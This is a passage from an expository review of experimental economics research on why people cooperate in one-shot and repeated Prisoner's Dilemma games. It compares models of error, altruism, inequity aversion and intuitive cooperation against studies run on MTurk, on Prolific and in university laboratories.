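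But selfish players may then try to defect before their partners do. If your partner plans to defect in round ten, you earn 48 points by doing the same and 50 by defecting from round nine. Once players learn to expect defection in round nine, defecting from round eight looks better, and so on back towards the first round. Economists call this unravelling.

Earlier experiments had shown defection moving to earlier rounds in this way, but a laboratory session is too short to show where the shift stops. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) used exactly these payoffs and had MTurk workers play on 20 consecutive weekdays in August 2015. They played 20 ten-round games a day, each with a new anonymous partner. Of the 113 people who started, 94 finished, having played about 375 games each.

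On the first day, more than 80 percent of players cooperated in the opening round. Over the following days, cooperation in the ninth and tenth rounds fell, as theorists of unravelling expect. The decline more or less stopped after about a week, and from the seventh day on the researchers could detect no significant day-to-day change in the round at which someone first defected. Cooperation across all rounds stayed above 84 percent all month.

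The players split into two groups. Fifty-eight of them gradually moved their first defection to earlier rounds. One wrote afterwards that they had set out to cooperate but, after being cheated repeatedly in the final rounds, began defecting first in the tenth round, then the ninth, then the eighth. The other 36, whom Mao and colleagues call resilient cooperators, hardly changed. In at least 80 percent of their games after the first week, they cooperated for as long as their partner did.

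Random error cannot explain these 36 people, because someone who makes frequent mistakes does not cooperate ten times in a row with one partner after another. In a survey at the end, 38 players said they had deliberately refused to defect first, and 33 of them were among the 36 the researchers had identified from choices in the game. Some said they cared about the other player's earnings, and others mentioned fairness or guilt. A few thought cooperating served their own interests in such a long experiment, and some gave no reason.

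The researchers also simulated the experiment on a computer. When every simulated player was selfish and learned from experience, defection spread back to the first round. When 40 percent were resilient cooperators, most of the others settled on defecting from around the ninth round and continued to do so for 4,000 games, because a selfish player who often meets a resilient cooperator loses too much by defecting early. The researchers estimated that resilient cooperators need to make up only about 10 percent of a population to stop cooperation from unravelling completely.

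These results contradict the claim that everyone who knows the game defects. After thousands of choices, more than a third of the players would still cooperate in a tenth round, when their partner could no longer reward them for it. Binmore could reply in two ways.

The first is that the tenth round was not really the end. Each session had fewer than 60 players and ran for 400 games, so everyone met the same people several times without knowing it. Binmore argues that even selfish people in small anonymous groups may cooperate for fear that one defection will set off others. But the resilient cooperators earned less than the other players on every day after the first, so if they were acting out of self-interest, they were not succeeding.

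The second reply, that the money was too small, has more force. Players earned an average of $4.47 a day, or about half a cent per point, so defecting in the final round gained a player about one cent and cost the partner two. If 60 percent of partners defect from round nine and 40 percent never defect first, a resilient cooperator averages 46.4 points a game and someone who defects from round nine averages 47.6. Over 375 games the difference comes to about $2, compared with the $87 that players earned on average from the games. Mao and colleagues call the cost of cooperating substantial, and it did appear reliably every day, but it was small in dollars. By contrast, the Santa Cruz students gained at least 20 cents each time they defected, and their cooperation vanished within about an hour.

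The lessons also wore off overnight. Cooperation was higher in the first game of a day than in the last game of the day before, by about 17 percentage points in the ninth round and about 14 in the tenth. An MTurk worker may have taken part in hundreds of academic studies, but if lessons fade this fast, the experience may not carry over to the next prisoner's dilemma.

### Playing against a robot

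When someone cooperates with another person, an observer can rarely tell whether they did so by mistake or out of kindness. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026) replaced the other person with a computer program and told players exactly how it would behave. The program cooperated until the player defected, then defected for the rest of the game. Players had to pass a quiz on the rules before they started, and in every round the screen showed what the program was about to do.

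Each round paid 75 points for mutual cooperation, 120 for defecting on a cooperating robot, 30 for mutual defection and 15 for cooperating with a defecting robot. After each round, the game continued with a probability δ (delta) that the players knew. A player who always cooperated could expect to earn

75 / (1 − δ),

and one who always defected could expect

120 + 30δ / (1 − δ).

The two amounts are equal when δ is 0.5. A player who wants only money should cooperate in every round if δ is higher than that and defect in every round if it is lower. Players didn't have to guess what the partner would do, and they had no reason to be kind to it.

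In the main experiment, 100 students at the University of California, Irvine, and 149 MTurk workers each played 24 games, with δ between 0.1 and 0.7. Two of the students and one of the MTurk workers made the best choice every time. In a later experiment with longer games, three of 101 students did so. More than half of the players in each group cooperated at least once after defecting in the same game. This could only lose them money, because the robot was certain to defect.

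People who made this many errors against a fully predictable machine probably also make errors against each other, which supports part of Binmore's case. But they erred in both directions. More than half cooperated in the first round when δ was 0.4 and they should have defected, and about a quarter defected when δ was 0.7 and they should have cooperated.

The logit model only partly fits these errors. As it predicts, players made the most mistakes when the two options were close in value. At a δ of 0.1, cooperating in every round earned a player 40 fewer points on average, and about 10 percent of the students cooperated in the first round. At 0.7, defecting in every round earned a player 60 fewer points, so the same λ implies that about 3 percent of students should have defected, but 24 percent did.

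Duffy and colleagues suggest that people who find a problem hard fall back on what usually works for them. In their model, a player estimates how much better cooperating is than defecting by combining two numbers:

estimate = w × (own calculation) + (1 − w) × (default).

The default is what cooperation is usually worth in similar situations outside the experiment. Players whose calculations are less reliable have a smaller w. A player cooperates if the estimate is positive. Unlike the simple logit model, this one allows cooperation rates above 50 percent, because a confused player with a favourable default will usually cooperate.

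Some evidence supports the view that players who know the game defect. Players who scored higher on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers earned more money and made fewer plainly costly mistakes. Among lower scorers, people who described themselves as patient cooperated more, though the link was weak on MTurk. Patience had no clear link to cooperation among higher scorers.

Practice had a modest effect in the main experiment. The share of best choices rose from 64 to 66 percent among students and from 59 to 62 percent on MTurk between the first 12 games and the last 12. Cooperation fell by 3 or 4 percentage points, and that fall on its own would look like a slow drift towards selfish play.

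In the experiment with longer games, cooperating was the best choice in two thirds of the games, and the cooperation rate rose from 51 percent in the first half to 64 percent in the second. The size of the rise is uncertain, because each player met the different values of δ in blocks, and the order of the blocks could have affected it. As Binmore would expect, players moved with experience towards whichever choice paid more, which was sometimes cooperation. A falling cooperation rate in a one-shot game is therefore no sign that people grow more selfish with experience. Even after 24 games, players were still making many mistakes.

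The robot games also give a rough estimate of how much one-shot cooperation could be error. When δ was 0.1, nine games in ten would be expected to end after one round, so the game was close to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In the first round, 26 percent of the MTurk workers cooperated, although they could not have been trying to help anyone. Among MTurk workers who had answered comprehension questions correctly and faced a human partner, 39 percent cooperated in the game by Horton and colleagues and about 47 percent in Capraro's pooled studies. The games and payments differed, and some people may cooperate with a robot out of habit. If the figures are taken at face value, though, confusion and habit together could account for somewhat more than half of the cooperation on MTurk, and the rest would depend on having a human partner.

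## The view that cooperators value the other player's payoff

If some cooperation depends on having a human partner, an obvious explanation is that many people care how much that partner earns. An ordinary person might willingly give up 30 cents so that a stranger gets 70.

Economists have expressed this idea in several formulas. A formula implies that some payoff changes should alter the cooperation rate and others should not, whereas the claim that people are kind would, alone, fit almost any rate.

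### Three models on the $0.70 matrix

In the simplest model, altruism, a player's utility is

own payoff + α × partner's payoff.

A selfish player has an α (alpha) of zero, and a player with an α of 1 values a stranger's dollar as much as their own. Charness and colleagues trace the idea to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who in 1881 called this number the coefficient of effective sympathy.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 0.70 + 0.70α and defecting is worth 1.00. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth α and defecting is worth 0.30 + 0.30α. In both cases, cooperating is better when 0.70α is more than 0.30, which means α must be above 3/7, or about 0.43. Players with an α above this threshold cooperate whatever they expect the partner to do, and those below it always defect. If altruism alone explained cooperation, the 47 percent of MTurk workers who cooperated would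 each value a stranger's dollar at 43 cents or more.

In other games the two thresholds can differ. Cooperating with a cooperator requires

α > (T − R) / (R − S),

and cooperating with a defector requires

α > (P − S) / (T − P).

Each fraction is what the player gives up divided by what the partner gains.

Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that people dislike unequal outcomes, a preference they call inequity aversion. Utility is then

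own payoff − γ × (amount the player is behind) − β × (amount the player is ahead).

Fehr and Schmidt assume that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, so γ is no smaller than β. They also assume that β is below 1, because a person with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to reduce their lead by a dollar.

Defecting on a cooperator in the MTurk matrix puts a player a dollar ahead, which is worth 1.00 − β. Mutual cooperation is worth 0.70, so a player with a β above 0.30 would rather return the partner's cooperation. Against a defector, however, cooperating leaves the player with no money and a dollar behind. Defecting pays 30 cents and keeps things equal, so an inequity-averse player never wants to cooperate with a defector. If q is again the probability that the partner cooperates, such a player cooperates only if

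q > (0.30 + γ) / (β + γ).

Given Fehr and Schmidt's limits on β and γ, the right-hand side of this condition can't fall below 0.65, so even the most inequity-averse player would cooperate only if they expected at least about two in three partners to do so. To match results from bargaining experiments, Fehr and Schmidt suggested that 40 percent of people have a β of 0.6 and the rest have 0.25 or less. Because γ can't be smaller than β, the 40 percent must have the two highest values of γ in the proposed distribution, 1 and 4. They would cooperate only if they expected more than 81 or 93 percent of partners, respectively, to do so. But no more than 40 percent of this population would ever cooperate, so people with accurate expectations would all defect. Inequity aversion can explain cooperation in this game only if cooperators are far too optimistic or people are more averse to being ahead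 than Fehr and Schmidt supposed.

Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, argued that the role of inequality had been exaggerated. They had 467 people make 1,697 decisions in 29 small games. Few participants would pay to reduce inequality by lowering someone else's payoff. About half would make a cheap sacrifice that increased inequality, provided it helped the other person by much more than it cost. Charness and Rabin concluded that people care about the total and, in particular, about whoever has least. A version of their model for any number of players gives utility as

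(1 − c) × own payoff + c × [m × lowest payoff + (1 − m) × total payoff].

Here c measures concern for everyone's payoffs, and m is the share of that concern reserved for the worst-off player. If m is 0, the formula reduces to simple altruism with c in place of α. If m is 1, a player cares about the partner only when the partner has less. Charness and Rabin's estimates look more like the second case, since their participants put a lot of weight on the other person's payoff when ahead and almost none when behind.

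On the MTurk matrix, a player who cares only about the worse off cooperates with a cooperator if c is above 0.30 and never cooperates with a defector. If c is 0.6, this player cooperates when q is above 0.5. This player needs much less optimism than an inequity-averse player because, although they get nothing from helping a defector, they don't resent the dollar the defector earns.

| Model | Cooperates with a cooperator if | Cooperates with a defector if |
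|---|---|---|
| Altruism | α > 0.43 | α > 0.43 |
| Inequity aversion | β > 0.30 | Never |
| Concern for the total and the worse off, in equal parts (m = 0.5) | c > 0.35 | c > 0.86 |

Charness and Rabin also found that people stop making sacrifices for someone who has just refused to make one. In a simultaneous game the partner hasn't yet done anything to resent, though a player may expect them to defect.

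Multiplying every payoff by ten changes none of these thresholds. In the Harvard version of the game, an altruist compares 7 + 7α with 10, so the threshold is still 3/7. The other two formulas also multiply amounts of money by fixed weights, so every utility becomes ten times larger and the same option stays better. The logit model of mistakes, by contrast, implies less cooperation at Harvard.

### Measuring relative payoffs

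So if people have social preferences of this kind, they should respond to the proportions among the payoffs. Researchers describe these proportions with a few indices:

- RISK = (P − S) / P, the share of the mutual-defection payoff that a player loses by cooperating with a defector.
- TEMPT = (T − R) / T, the share of the temptation payoff that a player gives up by cooperating with a cooperator.
- EFF = (R − P) / R, the share of the mutual-cooperation payoff that disappears if both players defect.
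- K = (R − P) / (T − S), an older index by the psychologist Anatol Rapoport, which compares the gain from mutual cooperation with the whole range of payoffs.

In the MTurk matrix, RISK is 1, TEMPT is 0.30, EFF is 0.57 and K is 0.40. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten changes none of these, but adding a constant changes the first three. If players think of the $0.50 participation fee as part of their winnings, RISK drops to 0.38, TEMPT to 0.20 and EFF to 0.33, while K stays at 0.40. Comparisons between studies with different fees are therefore somewhat unreliable, and varying the payoffs within one study is safer.

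### Eight games that differ in one index at a time

This is why Gächter and colleagues chose these eight games. Each index takes either a low or a high value (0.55 or 0.90 for RISK, 0.17 or 0.38 for TEMPT, 0.20 or 0.60 for EFF), and the games cover every combination.

R is 500 points throughout. The table also shows the α an altruist would need in order to cooperate with a cooperator, with a defector, and with a partner who is equally likely to be either.

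| Game | T | P | S | α, cooperator | α, defector | α, even odds | Students, eight games each | MTurk, eight games each | MTurk, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | 600 | 200 | 90 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 49% | 59% | 61% |
| G2 | 600 | 200 | 20 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 45% | 60% | 64% |
| G3 | 800 | 200 | 90 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 36% | 47% | 59% |
| G4 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 38% | 40% | 53% |
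| G5 | 600 | 400 | 180 | 0.31 | 1.10 | 0.62 | 38% | 50% | 47% |
| G6 | 600 | 400 | 40 | 0.22 | 1.80 | 0.70 | 33% | 48% | 50% |
| G7 | 800 | 400 | 180 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 28% | 45% | 56% |
| G8 | 800 | 400 | 40 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 28% | 42% | 53% |

Cooperation ranged from 28 to 49 percent among the Nottingham students and from 40 to 60 percent among the MTurk workers who played all eight games. Among the 1,609 workers who played just one game each, it ranged from 47 to 64 percent.

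G1 and G8 are the easiest to compare with the altruism model. In G1, a player who cooperates gives up 100 points and the partner gets 410 more if the partner cooperates, or gives up 110 and the partner gets 400 more if the partner defects. The thresholds for α are therefore about 0.24 (100/410) and 0.28 (110/400). In G8 they are about 0.65 (300/460) and 0.90 (360/400). Anyone with an α between 0.28 and 0.65 should therefore cooperate in G1 and defect in G8, whatever they expect the partner to do.

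The cooperation rate did fall between the two games, by 21 percentage points among students and by 17 among workers who saw all eight games. Among workers who played only one, it fell by 8 points, which could be chance with about 200 people in each game. The model's main difficulty is the level of cooperation in G8. If altruism explains it, 53 percent of the workers who played only G8 valued a stranger's money at least two thirds as much as their own. Some people may be that generous, but that share seems high.

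Averaging over all eight games shows the effect of each index more clearly. When EFF was high, cooperation was about 10 points higher among students, 5 points higher among workers who played eight games and 8 points higher among workers who played one. Raising RISK changed cooperation by at most 3 points in any group, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. High TEMPT lowered cooperation by about 9 points among students and 11 among workers who played eight games, but had no visible effect on workers who played one.

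So EFF was the only index that mattered in every study. It was also the only one with a clear effect in a preliminary laboratory experiment, in which 62 people played 15 games and cooperated between 37 and 77 percent of the time.

Gächter and colleagues were surprised to find no effect of TEMPT. In the plan they registered before the single-game experiment, they described temptation as the most important of the three indices in their earlier data, and they chose the sample size to detect its effect again. The sample was large enough to show that moving from low to high TEMPT could plausibly have lowered cooperation by about 5 points, but hardly by the 9 to 11 points seen among people who played all eight games.

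Gächter and colleagues suggest that people notice the temptation payoff mainly when it changes from one game to the next. Seeing T rise from 600 to 800 reminds them how much they could make by defecting, while people who see only one table have nothing to compare it with. Alternatively, people who saw eight tables may have reacted to the changes because they thought they were expected to. Either way, the single-game experiment is the better guide to one-shot play.

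Gächter and colleagues point out that RISK matters only to someone who expects the partner to defect, and most such people want to defect anyway. The altruism model offers another reason why RISK would have little effect. Going from low to high RISK raises the even-odds threshold by only about 0.05 on average. Going from low to high TEMPT raises it by about 0.11. With a larger T, a player gives up more money by cooperating with a cooperator, but this is partly offset because cooperating with a defector also gives the defector more. Going from high to low EFF raises the threshold by about 0.34. An altruist who can't guess what the partner will do should therefore respond strongly to EFF, a little to TEMPT and hardly at all to RISK. The single-game results look much like this, and so do the student results, apart from a larger response to TEMPT.

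Selfish players who make mistakes might produce some of the EFF effect. The researchers held RISK constant as a proportion, so when they doubled P from 200 to 400, the number of points lost by cooperating with a defector also doubled, from 110 in G1 to 220 in G5. Careless players would be more careful to avoid the larger loss. But they should also have been more careful when T − R tripled from 100 to 300 points, and the workers who played one game apparently weren't. And in the single-game experiment, all four high-EFF games had cooperation rates above 50 percent, the highest rate the logit model allows for selfish players.

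In the eight-game experiment, a quarter of the students defected in every game, as Nash equilibrium predicts, 8 percent always cooperated, and the other two thirds switched. Among MTurk workers, 17 percent always defected and 13 percent always cooperated. Much, but not all, of the switching fits the idea that each person has a threshold. Thirty percent of students and 36 percent of workers at least once cooperated in a low-EFF game but defected in the high-EFF game that otherwise matched it. A person with fixed social preferences and steady expectations would not do this.

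Some workers in the single-game experiment may not have looked closely at the payoffs. When asked how likely the partner was to choose A, most gave a high number whether A meant cooperating or defecting. Workers who ignore the payoffs reduce the average response to them, so the effect on attentive workers could be larger than the measured effect.

### Other ways of changing the payoffs

Charness and colleagues ran a particularly clean laboratory test, in which 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each made a single choice in one of the four games that differ only in R. The cooperation rate was 23 percent when R was $3, 34 percent at $4, 51 percent at $5 and 60 percent at $6.

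This is hard to explain if players are selfish and make random errors. The logit model, fitted to the 23 percent cooperation rate at $3, predicts about 33 percent at $6, but 60 percent cooperated. Among participants who expected the same amount of cooperation, those with higher scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, were also more likely to cooperate. The cooperation rate was about 3 percentage points higher for each extra 100 points. In Snowberg and Yariv's data, people who did better on reasoning tasks were more likely to defect, so ability may not consistently make people more or less cooperative. But the Santa Barbara students who cooperated don't seem to have been the ones who failed to follow the instructions.

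Raising R changes EFF and TEMPT together, so this experiment can't separate them, but its results can be compared with the altruism model. At even odds, the required α is 0.71 with R at $3, then 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20 as R rises. The Nottingham students played different games in another country, yet their cooperation rates at similar thresholds were close to those in Santa Barbara. In Nottingham, 28 percent cooperated at a threshold of 0.72, compared with 23 percent in Santa Barbara at 0.71, and 45 percent cooperated at 0.32, compared with 51 percent at 0.33. The Harvard players also fit, with 37 percent cooperating at a threshold of 0.43, although there were only 30 of them. For students, at least, a single distribution of kindness predicts roughly how many will cooperate in games with different payoffs.

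The MTurk samples are much less consistent. At thresholds between 0.41 and 0.50, cooperation rates range from 33 percent in the baseline group of the moral-question experiment to 59 percent in G3.

Inequity aversion explains the Santa Barbara data poorly. After choosing, participants guessed how many others had cooperated, and those who had cooperated with R at $3 guessed 47 percent on average. Even a player with the largest β the model allows would need to expect more than 78 percent cooperation to cooperate in that game. With R at $4, the minimum is 70 percent, and cooperators guessed 59 percent. The average guess exceeded the minimum only with R at $5 or $6, and only for players who dislike being ahead almost as much as the model permits. Most of these cooperators can't have been acting on Fehr and Schmidt's preferences, unless they expected much more cooperation when choosing than they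 guessed afterwards.

In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) varied the benefit of cooperation. They gave each of 308 MTurk workers 10 cents and let them transfer any part of it to a partner. They multiplied transfers by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, showed each worker only one multiplier, and turned away anyone who failed the comprehension questions. An altruist should transfer everything if α is above 1 divided by the multiplier and nothing otherwise, so the threshold falls from 0.5 with a multiplier of 2 to 0.1 with a multiplier of 10.

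As the multiplier rose, more people gave everything and fewer gave nothing, but the effect was modest. Each extra unit of the multiplier raised the average transfer by about 2.4 percent of the 10 cents, so going from 2 to 10 raised it by about 19 percent of the 10 cents. It is surprising that so many workers who keep their money at a multiplier of 2 would still keep it at 10, when each cent they gave up would give someone else ten.

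Across all the multipliers, 52 percent of workers gave everything, 22 percent gave nothing and 19 percent gave exactly half. The share giving half stayed the same as the multiplier changed. None of the three models predicts a cluster at exactly half. The altruism formula is linear, so if one cent is worth giving, all ten are, and otherwise none are. Inequity-averse people would want to match their partner's transfer, so they might give half, but only if they expected their partner to do the same.

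Capraro and colleagues asked these workers to explain their choices. About a quarter of the explanations mentioned fairness, although giving away half your money doesn't equalise payoffs when the transfer grows and the partner is transferring too. Others said they expected the partner to give half, or were unsure and hedged. Some called giving half a compromise between generosity and self-interest. These people seem to have cared about the partner, but they were following a rule of thumb instead of working out each player's payoff. In the usual game, where players can only cooperate or defect, they would be indistinguishable from other cooperators or defectors.

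The same workers then played a dictator game, where money given to a stranger is not multiplied. Almost everyone who gave in the dictator game had also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but many cooperators gave nothing in the dictator game. Altruism predicts this asymmetry, because someone willing to give up a cent so that a stranger gets one should also do it when the stranger gets two, while someone with an α of 0.6 will do it only when the stranger gets two. The correlation between the two games was 0.56, though people may have been trying to look consistent, since they played one game straight after the other.

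The economist Friederike Mengel looked for payoff effects by comparing 73 games from published experiments in which people played once or met a new partner each time. Mengel found that RISK best explained the differences in cooperation, that EFF also mattered, and that TEMPT did not matter once the other two were taken into account. This seems to contradict the finding that RISK has no effect.

Gächter and colleagues reanalysed the data and noticed that some of the 73 games weren't prisoner's dilemmas. In a few of them P equals S, so a player loses nothing by cooperating with a defector. When they dropped the games that break T > R > P > S, 66 remained and the estimated effect of RISK fell by nearly half. When they also required 2R > T + S, 36 remained and the effect of RISK was about a sixth of Mengel's figure and no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect of EFF stayed about the same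 size.

With only 36 games, though, the estimate is so imprecise that an effect of RISK as large as Mengel's is barely possible. In the same analysis, the estimated effect of TEMPT became large and negative, with an even wider margin of error. Published experiments also differ in many ways besides their payoffs, including their instructions and participants. The reanalysis is a good reason not to rely on the pooled result, but the controlled experiments are better evidence that RISK makes little difference.

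### Cooperating when defection costs nobody anything

Some people will cooperate even when the group has nothing to gain from it. In August 2023, a Twitter poll asked people to choose a blue pill or a red pill. If more than half chose blue, everyone would live; otherwise, only those who chose red would. Everyone would also live if they all chose red, but 65 percent of more than 68,000 respondents chose blue.

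Konovalov, Luzyanin and Popov (2025), in *Unrewarded Cooperation*, turned the poll into a game for money and recruited 98 people on Prolific to play it in fixed groups of seven for ten rounds. In each round, defectors always received £1, while cooperators received £1 if at least four of the seven cooperated and nothing otherwise. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because defecting earns nothing extra when enough others cooperate, and mutual cooperation pays no more than mutual defection. A selfish player can't gain by cooperating and may lose £1.

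Players cooperated 70 percent of the time. Several explanations for this are unlikely. Players chose between a circle and a triangle, and the researchers swapped the meanings of the shapes between groups, so neither a nice-sounding label nor a favourite shape can account for the result. Misplaced optimism can't account for it either, since a selfish player who is certain that everyone else will cooperate still earns more by defecting. If selfish players made random errors, as in the logit model, they would cooperate at most 50 percent of the time. The rate would also be at most 50 percent if some people chose at random and the rest reasoned about what those people would do, because the reasoners would all defect.

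Concern for others can explain this cooperation. A player's choice affects the rest of the group only when exactly three of the other six cooperate, because a fourth cooperator then saves each of those three a pound. If each of the others cooperates with a probability of 0.7, the chance of this is about 19 percent. A cooperator loses their own pound when fewer than three others cooperate, which has a chance of about 7 percent. In Charness and Rabin's model, a player who cares about the total needs a weight c of only 0.13 to cooperate, and one who cares only about the worst off needs 0.28. Both are much smaller than the weights required in the MTurk matrix.

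Konovalov and colleagues then changed the payoffs. In one version, cooperators received £0.50 instead of nothing when too few people joined them. In another, the £1 reward became £2. Charness and Rabin's model implies that neither change should move the thresholds. The first change halves both what a failed cooperator loses and what a fourth cooperator saves the other three, and the second doubles both, so the difference between the two payoffs cancels out of the comparison. Altruism and inequity aversion have the same implication, for the same reason.

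Cooperation nevertheless fell to 59 percent in the first version and 44 percent in the second. To account for this, the researchers let concern for others grow more slowly than the amounts involved. They replaced the bracket in the model with a function of the other players' payoffs,

(sum of each other player's payoff to the power r)^(1/k),

with k larger than r. Doubling every payoff then doubles what the player stands to lose but multiplies the benefit to others by only 2^(r/k), which is less than 2. Such a person is generous with pennies and more careful with pounds.

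It may be too early to abandon the simpler model on this evidence. Only 14 people, in two groups, played for £2. In the first round, 71 percent of them cooperated, the same rate as in the original version. They differed from the other groups only later, after seeing how their own group behaved, and with just two groups that difference could be due to chance. The fall to 59 percent in the other version was not statistically significant for individual choices, although the researchers found that fewer groups reached four cooperators. The high rate of cooperation in the original game is better supported, and it shows that selfish motives have little to do with some people's choices.

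### Unequal rewards and known choices

In most of these experiments both players earn the same reward, R, from mutual cooperation. Raising R then makes mutual cooperation more attractive to people who care about the total payoff, the worse-off player's payoff or equality, so it can't show which of these motivates them. Schneider and Shields (2022), in *Motives for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, separated these motives by making the two players' rewards for mutual cooperation unequal. They recruited 150 undergraduates at a private university in California and kept T, P and S at $7, $2 and $1.

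In one game, mutual cooperation paid both players $4. In another, it paid one player $4 and the other $6. The player who gets $4 either way can do a stranger more good in the second game while giving up the same amount. Someone who cares about the total payoff should be more willing to cooperate in it. Someone who cares only about the worse-off player should be equally willing, since the lower payoff is still $4, and someone who dislikes inequality should be less willing.

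Cooperation among these players fell from 37 to 24 percent, which fits inequity aversion and is hard to explain if people want to maximise the total payoff. When Schneider and Shields fitted each model to the whole set of choices, inequity aversion did best, with concern for the worse off close behind. Concern for the total did much worse, and pure selfishness did worst. A mixture of types fitted better than any single one. They estimated that 19 percent of the students were selfish, 32 percent disliked inequality, 34 percent cared about the worse off and 16 percent cared about the total. Leaving out the last group hardly affected the fit.

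These results seem at odds with those of Charness and Rabin, who found people quite willing to increase inequality for a good cause. Perhaps people are happy to help someone who is ahead when they expect nothing in return, but resent a joint venture in which both take a risk and the partner gets the larger share. The exact proportions of types deserve little weight because there were only 75 people in each role.

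Schneider and Shields also multiplied every payoff in the $4 game by five. Cooperation fell from 36 to 30 percent, but all their models predict no change.

Their most useful addition was to have the same students play sequentially. Before learning whether they would move first or second, all of them said what they would do if their partner had already cooperated or had already defected. In the game where mutual cooperation paid $6 each, 57 percent said they would cooperate with a cooperator and 4 percent with a defector.

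Simple altruism can't explain this gap. Cooperating costs the player $1 and brings the partner $5 whatever the partner has done, so anyone with an α above 0.20 would cooperate in both cases, and almost nobody did. Altruism predicted the students' cooperation rates rather well in simultaneous games, so the formula must be approximating a more conditional sort of kindness. Inequity aversion and concern for the worse off could both explain this, since they give a player reasons to help a cooperator and none to help a defector. A simpler possibility is that people don't want to be kind to someone who has just defected against them.

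The sequential choices also weaken the case that inequality is the main motive. Among players who would get $4, 37 percent would return a partner's cooperation when the partner also got $4, and 35 percent would when the partner got $6. If unequal rewards put people off cooperating, they should do so at least as much when the unequal outcome is certain. The larger drop in the simultaneous game may have come partly from doubt that the partner would cooperate, although these players expected only slightly less cooperation from a partner who stood to get $6.

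## The view that cooperation comes from habit or from expectations about the other player

Schneider and Shields found that students often cooperated when they knew their partner had cooperated, but almost never when they knew their partner had defected. In the ordinary one-shot game, players choose without knowing what their partner has done, so they may do what usually works for them in daily life or act on a guess about the partner.

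Cooperation may be a habit learned in daily life, where people rarely play a true one-shot game. Someone who cheats a colleague or a shopkeeper will probably meet that person again, so cooperating usually works out better. The psychologist David Rand and colleagues proposed that people turn whatever usually works into a rule of thumb, or heuristic, and apply it without much thought, even to an anonymous stranger on MTurk. They call this the social heuristics hypothesis. People who stop to think may notice that this partner can't reward or punish them, and defect.

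Binmore also believes that newcomers bring their norms from outside the laboratory, but he expects them to drop those norms over many games. Rand and colleagues, who make a prediction about a single decision, expect some people's first impulse to be cooperative and other people's to be selfish, depending on the lives they lead. In a one-shot game, they predict, further thought should only push people towards defection, so hurrying people should raise the cooperation rate or leave it unchanged.

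### Deciding within ten seconds

In 2012, Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak tested this with two public goods games, one on MTurk and one in a laboratory. Some participants had to decide within ten seconds how much to contribute, and others had to wait at least ten seconds. About half of the hurried participants answered too late. Among those who followed the time rule, the hurried participants contributed more in both experiments. With everyone included, the difference was significant only when the two experiments were combined.

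Dropping the slow participants can create a difference between the groups even if the instructions have no effect. Suppose that a third of people are naturally quick and give 70 percent of their money, while the rest are slow and give 55 percent, whatever the instructions. The overall average is 60 percent. Under time pressure, only the quick third meets the limit, so those left in the analysis give 70 percent. Nearly everyone can wait ten seconds, so the other group still averages 60 percent, which is 10 points lower.

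Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the laboratory experiment in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with Rand's advice on the design. Each of 3,596 students received $4, or a similar amount in local currency, and chose how much to put in a pot that the experimenters doubled and split among four people. With everyone included, the hurried students gave 0.37 percentage points less of their money than those who had to wait, with a confidence interval from 2.6 points less to 1.9 points more. In the original laboratory data the hurried group had given 8.6 points more, but that estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect.

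Only 34 percent of the hurried students in the replication answered in time. When Bouwmeester and colleagues excluded everyone who broke the time rule, as the original researchers had done, a gap of 10.4 points appeared. The imaginary example produces a gap of about that size without any effect of time pressure. Rand and colleagues had themselves found that people who decide faster tend to cooperate more.

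Including everyone has a drawback too, because if most people ignore an instruction, the comparison can hide a real effect on the few who obeyed. In the replication, the instruction raised the share of students deciding within ten seconds from 7.5 to 34 percent, or by about 27 points. If it affected only the students it pushed under the limit, the confidence interval still allows an effect on them of up to about 7 points (1.86 / 0.27). So the replication makes a large effect of hurrying people unlikely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. Leaving out students who had taken part in similar studies, or who had misunderstood the game, did not make the effect appear.

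*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016) pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants and similarly found that people cooperated more when experimenters encouraged them to rely on intuition. But among the studies that used time pressure, the effect was 4.3 points excluding participants who broke the timing rules and 1.3 points including everyone.

Researchers later pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found that the average effect of intuition was positive but smaller than in earlier estimates. It depended entirely on six experiments that had asked people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Participants may well take that request as a hint to be generous, so positive results from these experiments are the weakest evidence for an effect of intuition. *Altruism, fast and slow*, a meta-analysis of 22 experiments on giving, found an overall effect very close to zero.

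### Hurrying workers in India

Most of this evidence comes from public goods games, but Capraro and Cococcioni (2018) used a prisoner's dilemma on MTurk in *Social setting, intuition, and experience in lab experiments interact to shape cooperative decision-making*. They recruited only workers in India and argued that corruption and weak institutions there give people little reason to trust strangers. If the social heuristics hypothesis is right, such people should have no habit of cooperating, so time pressure should not make them cooperate more.

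Each worker had 20 cents and could transfer any part of it to a partner, who received double. Half had to decide within ten seconds, and the other half had to wait at least 30 seconds. Of 949 participants, only 449 passed the comprehension questions. Among those, the hurried workers transferred 27.9 percent of their money and the others 28.6 percent. Many of the hurried workers missed the limit, but they took 20 seconds on average, against 46 for the others.

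The hypothesis predicts this result for India, but so does the view that time pressure makes no difference anywhere. The researchers didn't measure how much these workers trusted people, so the idea that the workers lacked a cooperative habit rests on an assumption about Indian society. As support, the researchers cite a similar American experiment in which workers transferred 52 percent. But only 33 percent of Americans cooperated in the baseline group of the moral-question experiment, where transfers were also doubled.

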